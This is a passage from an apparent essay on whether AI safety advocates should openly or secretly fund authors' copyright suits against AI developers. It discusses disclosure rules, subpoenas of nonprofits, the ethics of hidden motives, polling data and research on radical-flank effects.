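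Secrecy worked for Thiel because he wanted to win a lawsuit and didn't much care what reporters thought of him. A movement that mainly asks people to believe its warnings has to care. Thiel was also an early donor to the institute Soares now runs, so journalists would be eager to make the comparison.

Secret funding would probably not stay secret. The federal court in San Francisco, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta, makes plaintiffs in proposed class actions disclose who is funding the claim. Advocates have also posted on public forums since 2022 about using copyright to slow AI, and any competent defence lawyer would find those posts.

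### Donors under scrutiny

Openness doesn't guarantee friendly coverage. In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund. Horizon had publicly announced its fellowships, and such arrangements are common in Washington. Critics quoted in the article still accused the network of steering Congress towards remote dangers and towards rules that could help leading developers, including Anthropic.

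Attacks of this kind have continued. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the people who test AI models for danger to the researchers who once advised social media companies on disinformation. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, complains about government ties and the political opinions of one evaluator's chief executive. Critics like these would dislike the safety movement whether or not it backed authors' lawsuits. But news that an AI safety foundation was secretly paying for a lawsuit would do far more damage than complaints about an executive's views on immigration, because ordinary readers would see it as a real scandal.

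Companies investigate their critics too. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI the previous December, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding the group. Calvin said Musk was not. The subpoena also asked for Encode's messages about SB 53, the California safety bill it was supporting.

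NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. One was the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had not filed anything in Musk's case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted records of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He later said the dispute had made it hard for the group to get insurance. Some of the public sympathised with the nonprofits, and Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, did too, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

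Encode came out of this fairly well because it had filed under its own name, had said why, and had nothing embarrassing to hide. A group that had secretly paid a novelist's lawyers would fare much worse under a subpoena, since its emails would show both the payment and the effort to conceal it. Even an honest group should set aside money for lawyers before it backs a suit and assume that a judge and reporters will eventually read its messages to the plaintiff.

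### Is it deceptive?

An advocate who helps authors in order to slow AI is supporting a copyright argument for the sake of a safety argument. Whether this is deceptive depends on what she leads people to believe.

A safety advocate who thinks Meta broke the law by downloading pirated novels, and tells a judge so, is saying what she believes, even if she mainly wants to slow Meta's research. American courts generally don't care why someone wants to win, as long as the claim is sound. Robert Levy, a libertarian lawyer who had never owned a gun, openly recruited the plaintiffs and paid for the case that established an individual right to keep a gun at home. He believed the constitutional argument.

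If a safety advocate writes articles about her love of novels and never mentions extinction, she is deceiving her readers, even if everything she writes about Meta is true. Her readers would probably judge her arguments differently if they knew her purpose. If she is helping a novelist sue, the novelist has a stronger right to know, since the two may disagree about a settlement.

Backing a suit is worse if the safety advocate privately thinks the training was fair use. A lawyer may argue a position she doubts, because everyone knows she speaks for a client. An advocate who files an amicus brief doesn't have that excuse, because she is telling the judge what she herself thinks.

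An amicus brief is also the easiest way to support a suit honestly, because federal appeals courts require whoever files one to explain their interest in the case and disclose outside funding. Encode (2024) was similarly open in a trial court, giving public safety as its reason for supporting Musk.

Encode's motive was legally relevant because a judge deciding on an injunction has to consider the public interest. The same is true in copyright cases. If an author wins and asks for an injunction, the developer will say that stopping its model would hurt the public. A safety group could respond with its real reason for backing the suit, which is that some delay would be good for the public. A judge might well be unpersuaded, particularly with the Justice Department on the other side.

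Courts can also reject honest briefs for reasons unrelated to their honesty. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file one in Musk's case. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won. This was good evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI pointed out that some of the twelve now worked for Anthropic. The judge turned the brief down because it made factual claims and didn't help with the legal questions before her. The former employees lost very little by trying, and people who read about it learned that they were willing to lose money for their opinions.

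### What polls and experiments suggest

Authors who sue AI companies have public sympathy. In February 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 10,133 American adults whether programs such as ChatGPT need to credit the sources they rely on. *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources they rely on* (2024) reports that 54% said yes and 14% said no. But about a third weren't sure, and crediting a source is a smaller demand than paying for it.

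The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter AI regulation, asked more directly about the New York Times's suit around the same time. 59% of respondents thought AI companies should not be allowed to train on publishers' content, and 70% thought the companies should pay for it. The institute described the case before asking, and many respondents had probably not thought about it before. Neither poll measured what people think of a safety group that pays for such a suit, so at most they show that advocates would be supporting a popular side.

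In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters blocked roads or damaged property, largely because they identified less with the protesters.

However, the same behaviour can make other members of the movement look better. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. They gave everyone the same description of a moderate group but varied what a second group did. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the moderates more, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands without radical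 tactics did not have this effect.

A study of real protests supports the same conclusion. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues compared surveys of about 1,400 people taken before and after the disruption. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. But the average change was small, about three percentage points, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests.

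These results only loosely fit a copyright suit. Most people regard suing a company as normal, so a suit should neither anger them as a blocked motorway does nor make other groups look better by comparison. The participants were also members of the public, whereas an engineer at OpenAI who reads that a safety group is trying to get her model destroyed may react more like a driver stuck on the M25.

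The moderates in both studies benefited because people could tell them apart from the radicals. If the Center for AI Safety funded a lawsuit, developers might become less willing to share models with its researchers, and people would not see it as the moderate alternative. A separate organisation, with its own name, staff and published list of donors, could back authors at less risk to the rest of the field. The two groups would have to be truly separate, because a defendant would probably subpoena both to check.
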